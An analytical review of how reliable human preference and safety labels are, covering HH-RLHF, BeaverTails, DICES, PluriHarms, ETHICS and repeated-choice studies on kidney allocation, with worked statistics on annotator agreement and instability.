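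The 15.11% figure is weak evidence about how accurately Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled. To get one label per text, Zhu and colleagues split each comparison in two and labelled the chosen conversation harmless and the rejected one harmful, even if both were harmful. If 43.7% of chosen responses are harmful, as in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, this step alone makes about 22% of the labels wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated that, before cleaning, a harmless text was about as likely to be labelled harmful as harmless, and they attribute this mainly to the split. When they kept the pairs together and asked the original question, which conversation was more harmful, they flagged only 5.4%.

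The red-teaming figure has a similar problem because Zhu and colleagues gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation. In one flagged exchange, a user asks for help with an unspecified plan and the assistant offers to help. Its "harmful" label presumably made sense only in light of the rest of the conversation.

People labelled single responses in the original BeaverTails data, so the method can be checked against human agreement. The estimated error rates were 15.4% for safe responses and 11.1% for unsafe ones. Two annotators with those rates would agree on about 77% of responses, not far below the 82% that the crowdworkers reached. Zhu and colleagues flagged only 6.96% of responses, about half of the errors they estimated, and they describe their cleaning as conservative.

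The 5.4% for Anthropic's pairs is also much too low to measure disagreement. If those were the only errors, two annotators would agree on about 90% of the comparisons. The method finds labels that differ from their neighbours, so it works poorly when two responses are close and the labels around them are mixed too. It also can't separate mistakes from minority opinions. If one annotator in five finds jokes about religion harmful, that person's labels will stand out just as careless ones do. The method will also miss a mistake that most annotators share.

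### Reward models as a second opinion

Auditors can score both responses in a comparison with a reward model and check whether the chosen one scores higher. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to HH-RLHF, using eight models that had done well on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. The last column of the table gives the result expected if each of the eight had picked between the responses at random, with equal odds.

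| Models that agree with the label | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | All HH-RLHF | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.02% | 6.78% | 7.11% | 0.4% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.94% | 14.23% | 18.66% | 35.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.74% | 36.59% | 37.16% | 63.3% |
| All 8 | 22.29% | 42.40% | 37.07% | 0.4% |

Fewer than half of the models agreed with the human label in 26% of all comparisons. The share was 39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness. This 18-point gap is far larger than the gap of 1.5 to 2.5 points between the two criteria when people judged the same pairs at Peking University. Something about the models or Anthropic's harmlessness pairs must account for the rest of the gap.

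Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found a similar number with a different method. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the score difference between the chosen and the rejected response across the models. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average was below zero, so the rejected response scored higher on average even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

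Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the validation data. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative averages, 54.4% of the pairs near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the most positive averages. In one pair near zero, the user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in and the other asked what kind of program, so neither choice seems like an error.

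### Why a contradicted label may still be right

A quarter of the labels can contradict a reward model even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose that 75% of people prefer the same response in every pair, and that a reward model always favours the majority's choice. If one random person labels each pair, 25% of the labels will contradict the model. Two random people would agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²), close to the 63% agreement Anthropic found between crowdworkers and researchers. The match is partly luck, because researchers aren't random crowdworkers and the ten models had already trained on the labels they contradicted. Still, the estimate from Wang and colleagues is about what ordinary disagreement would produce, and it doesn't show that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

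The eight models' judgments are not independent. The committee was unanimous, for or against the label, on 44% of comparisons, whereas eight coin flips would all match less than 1% of the time. Many of these were presumably easy cases, but reward models also often learn from the same preference datasets and can pick up the same biases, such as favoring long answers. Yeh and colleagues chose outside models because models trained on HH-RLHF might reproduce its errors, and they acknowledge that their committee may also differ from real human preferences.

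The models may also apply a different standard from the crowdworkers, who were told to consider only harm. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* counted nearly half of the responses the crowdworkers chose as unhelpful. A reward model for general quality might well score a fluent harmful answer above harmless nonsense, even though a crowdworker who chose the nonsense would have followed the instructions correctly. This could explain part of the large gap between harmlessness and helpfulness.

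Another part comes from pairs with no good answer, because people who agree that two responses are equally bad will look inconsistent if they have to pick one. Yeh and colleagues asked three people to judge 160 comparisons, 40 from each row of the table, and allowed them to answer that both responses were good or both were bad. "Both are bad" was a common answer for harmlessness. Agreement between the three was higher on harmlessness than on helpfulness, the reverse of the Peking University results, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that the "both are bad" answer explains this.

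Yeh and colleagues used the three annotators' explanations of their answers to identify six sources of unreliable labels. The first column of figures covers comparisons where all eight models and the majority of the three annotators disagreed with the original label. The other columns cover comparisons where the majority found both responses bad and those where the three annotators disagreed with one another.

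| Source of unreliability | Label opposed | Both bad | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one mislabelled example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The chosen response suggested board games again, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. People might also disagree because a question is subjective, such as a request for travel tips when one person would rather go shopping and another would rather visit a zoo. People with different criteria may disagree about whether an assistant should answer at once or ask a follow-up question first. People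 with different thresholds see the same flaw but disagree about whether it matters.

Only the first source is clearly a label error, meaning a choice the annotator would take back after noticing the mistake. The annotator may have misread a response or clicked the wrong button. A disagreement is legitimate if both people understood the responses and the instructions and would still choose differently. When both responses are equally harmful, neither description fits, because the annotator had to choose one without a reason to prefer it.

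*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise and preference ambiguity as separate problems, but its description of noise includes both mistakes and disagreement between annotators. Yeh and colleagues found that mistakes explained only 2% of the cases where their annotators disagreed, while subjective questions, criteria and thresholds explained 94%, so this description would group very different things together.

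The table also allows a rough estimate of real errors. Yeh and colleagues sampled 40 of the comparisons whose label every model opposed. The percentages in the "Label opposed" column fit a count of 33 of these, 21 of them plain mistakes. Comparisons that every model opposed make up 7.11% of HH-RLHF, so plain mistakes of this kind affect a little under 4% of the dataset. The sample is small, and mistakes that at least one model endorsed would add to the total, but 4% is still much closer to the 5.4% that Zhu and colleagues flagged than to the 25% that both reward-model audits found.

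### What cleaning did to trained models

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, GPT-2 Large, an older model without safety training, refused 61% of unsafe prompts after training on the full, unmodified HH-RLHF dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness part alone. But it also refused 34% of safe prompts, and 20% of its responses contained the word "sorry". The auditors suspect that it had learned from the many chosen responses in which a model simply failed to understand. Removing every prompt that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as names of ethnic groups, from the training data cut refusals of safe prompts to 23%, but also cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 49%.

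Wang and colleagues sorted the data by average score difference and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths, where the labels are most suspect, did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest fifth improved the results. This confirms that those labels go against the general pattern of the data, as both mistakes and minority opinions would. GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set used in this analysis, so a model could score better by moving closer to GPT-4's preferences.

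Cleaning the test data along with the training data makes the gains look larger. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs rose from 63.74% to 70.32% after cleaning, but they tested the model trained on raw labels against raw labels and the model trained on cleaned labels against cleaned ones. When they tested both models on only the pairs where the raw and cleaned labels agreed, the first scored 70.16% and the second 72.21%. Most of the original gain therefore came from an easier test, and about two points from better training data.

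Yeh and colleagues treated the sources of unreliability differently. They reversed the labels that all eight models opposed, removed harmlessness comparisons whose labels only one to three models supported, and kept the rest to preserve differences of opinion. GPT-4o judged an assistant trained on the revised data at least as good as one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. This figure includes ties, so two equally good assistants would be expected to score above 50%. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was again tested on its own version of the test set.

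In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and found that removing suspect comparisons generally worked better than reversing their labels. The difference was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. An assistant trained on the uncleaned data got an average score of 6.3 from a separate reward model. The score rose to 8.5 when Yeh and Li removed comparisons where most of a six-model committee disagreed with the label, but fell to 3.2 when they reversed those labels instead. If the labels had simply been wrong, reversing them should have helped. Removing only the comparisons where all six models disagreed with the label also lowered the score, to 3.3, although these should have been the most obvious errors.

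Better results after removal don't prove that the removed labels were wrong. One of the 13 methods ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most complex requests. On HH-RLHF, the assistant trained on this selection won or tied against the original in 76% of cases, compared with 70.5% for removal by majority vote. Yeh and Li also examined 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee had marked as unreliable. They found many vague prompts and bare greetings, but some of the labels were correct. Without verified answers, they could not calculate how many correct labels each method removes.

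## Harm and ethics studies with many raters per item

When a comparison has only one label, auditors can only guess how many other people would have made the same choice. Studies that show each item to tens or hundreds of people can measure this directly. They distinguish items on which nearly everyone agrees from items that divide people evenly, a difference that an average agreement rate doesn't show.

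The number of raters matters because small groups often look more united than the population they come from. If half of all people would call a response harmful, five raters will still split 5 to 0 or 4 to 1 about 38% of the time. With 100 raters, the share who call it harmful will usually be within 10 percentage points of the true share.

### Two datasets with the same agreement rate

The agreement rates recorded for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, between 61% and 63%, could reflect either of two patterns of disagreement. In the first, everyone agrees on a quarter of the comparisons and raters split evenly on the rest. In the second, 75% of raters prefer one response and 25% prefer the other on each comparison. Two randomly chosen raters would agree on 62.5% of comparisons in both cases (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 in the first, 0.75² + 0.25² in the second).

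Five raters per item would begin to reveal the difference:

| Vote among five raters | Unanimous items and coin flips | 75% majority on every item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 30% | 24% |
| 4 to 1 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 to 2 | 47% | 35% |

With 100 raters per item, the items in the first dataset would clearly cluster at 100% and around 50%, and those in the second around 75%.

The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for more labels. In the second dataset, a single rater picks the more popular response 75% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 90% of the time. In the first, extra raters don't help, because one label is enough for a unanimous item and an evenly divided item has no majority to find. The best possible reward model would also score higher on the second dataset. A reader therefore can't tell from a reported rate of 62.5% whether people mostly lean the same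 way or are evenly divided on most items.

### Safe or unsafe: the DICES conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety judgments on conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into a bad answer. In the part with the most raters, 123 people in the United States each judged the chatbot's last response in all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second part has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in the United States and India.

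Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the rater's overall judgment "unsafe". In the 350-conversation part, just over 60% of the overall judgments were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) found low agreement within each racial or ethnic group, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.145 to 0.215. If every group used the three labels in the overall proportions, two members of the same group would agree on about 56% to 60% of conversations, compared with 48% by chance. For comparison, the safe-or-unsafe labels in BeaverTails had a kappa of 0.63.

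So the high agreement in BeaverTails is not a general property of yes-or-no questions about safety. Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters for their different backgrounds and used conversations designed to be provocative. Their scoring rule also magnifies small differences. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of the questions will call 28% of perfectly safe conversations unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rule also magnifies disagreement over a single category, such as whether a chatbot may express a political view.

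Prabhakaran and colleagues note that other measures gave much higher agreement on the same data. They suggest that alpha may overcorrect for the surplus of "safe" labels, and that more raters create many more pairs who can disagree. The second explanation is doubtful, since alpha depends on the average disagreement within pairs, which doesn't grow with the number of pairs. A simpler explanation is that one of the other measures is the share of raters who chose the most popular label, which is usually higher than the share of pairs who agree.

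The majority label was also a poor substitute for an expert's. A trust and safety specialist labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a panel of five checked the label. The crowd majority differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true on 4%. Careless errors on both sides would not usually be so lopsided, so the experts probably had a stricter standard. Taking a majority adds to the effect, because a conversation that 45% of raters find unsafe is labelled "safe".

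The raters were strict in other respects. Movva, Koh and Pierson (*Annotation alignment*, 2024) had GPT-4 rate the same conversations and found 27 that it rated safe but more than half of the raters had called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous reply, such as recommending honest communication in a relationship. Whether such a reply is unsafe depends on whether a chatbot should give this kind of advice at all, and a rater's answer will depend heavily on the instructions.

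### How much demographic groups explain

In one DICES conversation, a user proposes to "look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 61 of the 104 raters called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans made Black raters more sensitive to the reference.

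Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a large group difference, but even here race accounts for only part of the disagreement. If "unsure" counts as not unsafe, a random Black rater and a random White rater would agree 44% of the time, compared with 58% for two Black raters and 54% for two White raters.

To test whether such differences across all 350 conversations could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the demographic labels among the raters many times. If a group's agreement is unusual, few random groups of the same size should match it. No age group or gender stood out on its own. Latine raters agreed with each other more than random groups did, and differences were larger when the analysis combined race and gender. Alpha was 0.238 among Latine women and 0.218 among White men, but only 0.073 among Asian women.

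Only two of the DICES results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. White men agreed with each other more than they agreed with everyone else, by a ratio of 1.26, and Latine women agreed unusually well with people outside their group. There were only nine White men and nine Asian women, so a few unusual people could have a large effect on either group's results. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the agreement among White men to their choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". That can't be the full explanation, because alpha is meant to discount agreement due only to a shared preference for one label.

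Homan and colleagues analyzed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, using a statistical model that accounts for both the rater and the conversation. They found that race and gender matter more in combination, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. All racial and ethnic groups responded to how harmful a conversation was. Indigenous and South Asian raters responded most strongly, though the estimate for Indigenous raters is based on ten people.

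Movva and colleagues measured how closely each rater's judgments correlated with GPT-4's and found about as much variation within demographic groups as across the whole pool. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 for all raters and ranged from 0.075 to 0.132 within groups. Similarity to GPT-4 is an indirect measure of how raters differ from each other, but the result suggests that a rater's race and gender do little to predict how they will judge safety. Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation less safe, and its answers were unrelated to the actual differences.

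Low agreement also occurs outside chatbot conversations and the United States. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed ratings from more than 4,000 people in eight regions of the world, who judged how offensive social media posts are. Each post had about 24 raters. Alpha within regions ranged from 0.087 to 0.143, so even people from the same region agreed only a little more than they would by chance.

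### Harm on a scale from 0 to 100

Anthropic had earlier found weak agreement on harm ratings in the red-teaming project that supplied most of the prompts for BeaverTails. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had reviewers rate how successful attempts to provoke a model had been, and the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as a success. Only a few reviewers rated each transcript, so the data can't show how opinion was distributed on any single transcript.

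Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people in the United States each rate 150 prompts, for a total of 15,000 ratings. Raters imagined that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate response to each prompt, then rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. Raters used their own values to judge everything in between.

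Li and colleagues looked for prompts that would divide people. They started with 5,692 risky prompts and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. For example, the versions of one prompt ranged from a question about the legal steps for buying a gun to a request for a guide to smuggling guns. They selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels of harm and only 2% from the two extremes.

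Raters agreed well at the ends of the scale. Three obviously harmful prompts that Li and colleagues added as a check averaged 92, and three obviously harmless ones averaged 7. Ratings varied most for prompts written to be moderately to fairly harmful. One prompt that divided raters was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. It could come from a researcher or from someone in danger, and raters had to weigh the two possibilities.

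Because of this selection, the spread of ratings in PluriHarms doesn't estimate how much people disagree about the prompts assistants usually receive. Li and colleagues also don't report an agreement coefficient, so there is no single figure to compare directly with the alphas from DICES.

Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm, explained 27% of the variance in the harm ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the model included interactions between traits. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

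A person's own past ratings were more useful. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict 50 of a rater's answers from the other 100. It missed by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Differences between raters therefore follow patterns that demographic categories mostly miss.

Some of those patterns may reflect how people use the scale more than their views about harm. If one person rates two prompts 40 and 60 and another rates them 70 and 90, they differ by 30 points on each prompt but agree about which is more harmful. GPT-4.1 could predict the second person's ratings better just by learning to add 30 points. This difference would disappear in a pairwise comparison, so a wide spread of ratings doesn't imply equally wide disagreement in a preference dataset.

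### Ethics datasets and the items they leave out

For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues had crowdworkers write short rules about everyday behaviour and estimate how many people would agree with each one. Each estimate is one worker's forecast of public opinion, so it can be wrong and can't be compared with an agreement rate from separate people judging the same item.

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi built *Scruples* (2021) from actual votes. Its larger part contains personal stories from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, with the full distribution of users' verdicts on whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. The smaller part is closer to a preference dataset: five crowdworkers read descriptions of two actions and choose the less ethical one. With only five votes, a 4 to 1 result could come from a population with a strong majority or one that is evenly split,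 so the votes are more informative about the dataset as a whole than about any one pair.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues took the opposite approach in ETHICS, which they introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They wanted to test whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgments, so they left out ambiguous cases. Their longer scenarios come from the same Reddit forum as the stories in *Scruples*, but they kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement among voters. With two possible verdicts, two randomly chosen voters therefore agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement on ETHICS is high because Hendrycks and colleagues selected for it, so it is not evidence that people usually agree about moral questions.

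How well such a filter works depends on the number of votes. Suppose a developer collects five votes per comparison and keeps only the unanimous ones. If every comparison has a 75% majority, as in the second example dataset above, 24% will pass. The released data will show perfect agreement, but a new rater will match the labels only about 75% of the time. In the first example dataset, about one in six of the items that pass will be evenly split comparisons whose five votes happened to agree. By contrast, a post with 75% support has practically no chance of passing a filter that requires 95% of 100 votes.

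Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, used the same forum but favoured the posts that ETHICS excludes. They collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas, about 400 for each, and deliberately included many that had divided users. The share of users in the minority ranged from zero to half. Because of how the posts were selected, ETHICS could give the impression that the forum's users nearly always agree, and this collection that they are constantly divided, so neither dataset gives the agreement rate for an ordinary post.

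Chen and colleagues also used a language model to classify each comment as certain or uncertain. When the minority was smaller than about 30%, its members usually sounded less certain than the majority. As the vote approached an even split, either side could sound more certain. This is some evidence that minority verdicts on divided dilemmas are not just careless mistakes, although people can sound confident without having thought carefully.

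They then tested whether knowing about such splits changes people's minds. In an experiment, 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas and then judged them again. In between, everyone except a control group received information about other people's verdicts. When participants saw only how many forum users agreed and disagreed with them, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person changed the verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Among people who weren't already fully confident, 25.9% became more confident after seeing these counts, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

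This is a reason to be cautious about any agreement rate from a public forum. Users can often read others' comments before they give a verdict, so their votes aren't independent as separate crowdworkers' labels are. Some of the voters behind the 95% agreement for the longer ETHICS scenarios could have followed an early majority. The experiment can't show how many did, because participants saw a summary of the final vote, not a discussion in progress.

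### Noise to reduce or information to keep

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each item has a correct label and that some annotators miss it. Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe the usual remedies in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*: developers take a majority vote, have annotators discuss their differences until they agree on a label, or remove disputed items as too hard. The last remedy produces the same selection as in ETHICS and removes the items on which people's values are most likely to differ.

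There is good evidence that some disagreement is noise. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 15% of their raters for faults such as rushing through the task or giving every conversation the same label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem goes beyond careless raters. They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no real opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In PluriHarms, they found that excluding the raters who rated similar prompts least consistently reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

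That result shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the filter also removed many of the more permissive raters. The scale itself could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent and will pass the filter easily.

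Removing bad raters can also remove dissent more directly. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with others as one sign that a DICES rater might be unreliable. They inspected these raters' answers by hand before excluding anyone, which protects raters with unusual but coherent views. A developer who applied the same rule automatically would raise the agreement rate partly by excluding raters with minority views.

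The argument for treating disagreement as information is that it follows patterns. Random errors would not make Black and White raters differ by 34 points on a conversation about lynching, or let GPT-4.1 predict a person's harm ratings better from that person's earlier ratings than from the group's. But the patterns found so far account for a modest part of the disagreement. Traits explain little of the variance in PluriHarms, and few group differences in DICES survive a strict test. A pattern can also come from a rater's habit of using high numbers rather than from their view of harm. The unexplained disagreement could reflect individual values that nobody has measured, or noise.

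Kraus and Kroll argue that how to interpret disagreement depends on the task. If annotators are counting how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone has miscounted. If they are deciding whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own beliefs, and reasonable people will give different answers. Even on tasks like this, Kraus and Kroll expect some of the disagreement to come from tiredness or unclear instructions, so they recommend short tasks, practice rounds and small trials to find out why people differ.

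They also warn against defining a subjective idea so tightly that everyone has to agree. In a study of television violence, researchers at UCLA achieved high agreement with a detailed coding scheme, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. The Peking University guidelines for harmlessness carry a similar risk.

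Some disagreement arises because annotators interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both have real preferences and may apply them consistently, but they are answering different questions. Recording their disagreement as a difference in values would be a mistake, as would taking a majority vote, so the developer needs to ask a clearer question.

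Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design or bad items. Having many raters doesn't solve this, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether it comes from two groups with firm views or from 100 people who are each unsure. Telling the two apart requires asking the same people again, but the raters in DICES and PluriHarms judged each item only once.

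## Asking the same person the same question again

Asking someone the same question repeatedly can help distinguish firm views from wavering ones. Researchers have done this most extensively with a medical choice between two patients who each need a kidney when only one kidney is available.

### Choosing between two patients up to 20 times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave online participants 60 pairwise comparisons of imaginary patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The descriptions in Study One covered expected extra years of life, dependent children, past drinking and serious crimes. Those in Study Two covered years of life, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work after the transplant, and obesity.

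Every session included the same six comparisons, shown once each in Study One and twice each in Study Two. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients between left and right and changed the order of the features to make participants less likely to notice the repeats. They then calculated response stability for each participant on each repeated comparison.

Study One recruited 30 people and Study Two recruited 82, but many dropped out. The results come from the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions. They may be more careful than those who left, in which case the results overstate how stable people's answers are.

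Three of the repeated pairs in Study Two had a clear favourite, and stability on them was 99.0% to 99.6%. On the three controversial pairs, where the more popular patient received between 53% and 72% of the choices, stability was 85.8% to 87.9%. Only one pair in Study One divided people that much, and its stability was 89.7%. People therefore departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs 10% to 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues give 10% to 18% in their abstract, but no pair in their tables is above 14.2%.

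A stability of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers would score well above 50%. Over ten presentations of a pair, one answer usually comes out ahead by luck, so a participant who chose at random would have an expected stability of 62%. With 20 presentations, the maximum for any pair in Study Two, it would be 59%. The average participant was therefore about two-thirds of the way from guessing to perfect stability. Individuals ranged from 50% to 100% on the controversial pairs, and only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer on any of the six repeated pairs.

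The 99% figure comes from pairs that posed almost no moral problem. In two of the three pairs, one patient was at least as well placed as the other on every feature. In the third, the favoured patient would work 10 fewer hours a week but live 15 years longer with the transplant than the other patient. High stability on these pairs shows that participants rarely misread or misclicked, but it is little evidence of how consistently they answer questions that involve a real trade-off.

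### How much of the disagreement is between people

One controversial pair in Study Two split participants almost evenly. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, would work 20 hours a week and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, would work 40 hours and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, yet their average stability was 86.4%.

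With that split, answers from two different people match about 50% of the time (0.529² + 0.471²). A person's own two answers match about 76% of the time if everyone has the average stability (0.864² + 0.136²). But stability varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points, which raises the figure to about 80% because perfectly stable people add more matches than unstable people take away. For example, two people with stabilities of 100% and 73% have nearly the same average stability, but they match their own answers 80% of the time on average.

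A developer with one label per annotator would see 50% agreement on this pair, a kappa of zero, and might conclude that the annotators had been guessing. The repeated answers show that most of them had a preference, split about evenly between the two patients. Asking everyone ten times and keeping each person's usual answer would remove the wavering but wouldn't bring the annotators closer to a consensus.

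The same calculation works for the other controversial pairs. The last column of the table compares how often one person's two answers differ with how often two people's answers differ. For the first pair, these rates are about 20% and 50%, so wavering accounts for about 40% of the disagreement and differences between people account for the other 60%.

| Split | Average stability | Two people's answers match | One person's two answers match | Share of disagreement between people |
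|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–47, Study Two | 86.4% | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| 63–37, Study Two | 85.8% | 53% | 79% | 54% |
| 72–28, Study Two | 87.9% | 60% | 82% | 56% |
| 59–41, Study One | 89.7% | 52% | 85% | 68% |

Most of the disagreement is therefore between people, but a third to nearly a half comes from individuals who answer the same question differently on different occasions. On the uncontroversial pairs, the few dissenting choices were probably all lapses. The less popular patient received at most 0.8% of the choices in Study Two, and a single participant who usually preferred that patient would have raised the share to about 1% or more.

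Boerstler and colleagues argue that the instability makes it hard to be certain that people favour the first patient in the 53–47 pair. The small number of participants is a bigger problem. Each person's wavering largely averages out over up to 20 answers, but with only 52 people, the 95% margin of error on the 52.9% figure is still about 10 points.

The repeated answers also change how many cycles to expect in one person's choices. If someone departs from a fixed ranking 13.6% of the time on each of three pairs, independently, about 12% of their triads will be cyclic. Using the 50% agreement between people instead would give 25%.

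Boerstler and colleagues also compared whole sessions. They trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then checked how often two models predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 73% to 75% for models of different people. The researchers found it surprising that people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others.

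This comparison probably makes the gap look too small. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the single-session models were trained on about 60 answers each and so were less precise. When Boerstler and colleagues tested the effect of small samples by generating answers from a fixed rule, single-session models trained on those answers still agreed only 88% to 89% of the time. Many of the possible pairs must also have an obvious answer, which raises agreement between different people.

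### A larger study with more trade-offs

An overlapping team repeated the experiment with many more people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, started with 1,410 participants and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Each patient now had eight features. The six repeated pairs appeared twice per session and varied in how evenly the features were balanced:

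- In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.
- Two other pairs had two features in favour of each patient, and the patients were equal on the remaining four.
- The last two pairs had four features in favour of each patient.

Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was clearly lower on the two easiest pairs than on the rest. With six to ten presentations of each pair, random guessing would produce an instability of 34% to 38%, so the highest observed rate was more than half the rate for guessing.

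The rates are higher than the 10% to 14% in the earlier experiments, possibly because of the extra features or differences in recruitment. Boerstler and colleagues admitted only people with an approval rating of at least 98% on the survey platform Prolific, while Keswani and colleagues recruited through Qualtrics. Even when seven of the eight features pointed the same way, the Qualtrics participants departed from their usual answer far more often than the 1% on Study Two's uncontroversial pairs, which suggests that carelessness played a larger part.

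Keswani and colleagues also tested how well models predicted the answers of stable and unstable participants. They split participants at the median on two measures, response stability and agreement between models trained on each person's separate sessions. They then trained a neural network for each participant with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they instead trained GPT-2, an older language model, on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but the model made more errors for every group.

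Part of this gap follows from how they formed the groups. A participant scores low on the second measure when models of their different sessions predict different choices, so a model trained on that person's answers will do worse on new ones. The size of the gap is more informative than its existence because it indicates how much accuracy a personalised model can lose when a person's preferences are unstable.

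Keswani and colleagues also checked for change over time by training a model on one session and testing it on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the model's errors increased in three of the four comparisons as the number of questions since training grew. Errors would have stayed level if these people had wavered at a constant rate around a fixed view, so either their views changed or their answers became more careless as the study went on.

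The stable participants changed in a different way, relying on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been saving effort because they were tired, or that practice may have helped them work out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that came from practice, but can't tell which occurred from the choices alone.

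### Dilemmas judged a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, in which somebody can save a group by causing one person's death. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

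About half of all ratings changed at least slightly, and on average, 14% of people switched from one side of the scale to the other. Switching sides was least common (8%) in the case of a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient to supply organs to five others. It was most common (20%) in the case of someone who could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one.

These are switch rates. If everyone has the same instability e, the switch rate is 2e(1 − e), so switch rates of 8%, 14% and 20% correspond to instabilities of about 4%, 8% and 11%.

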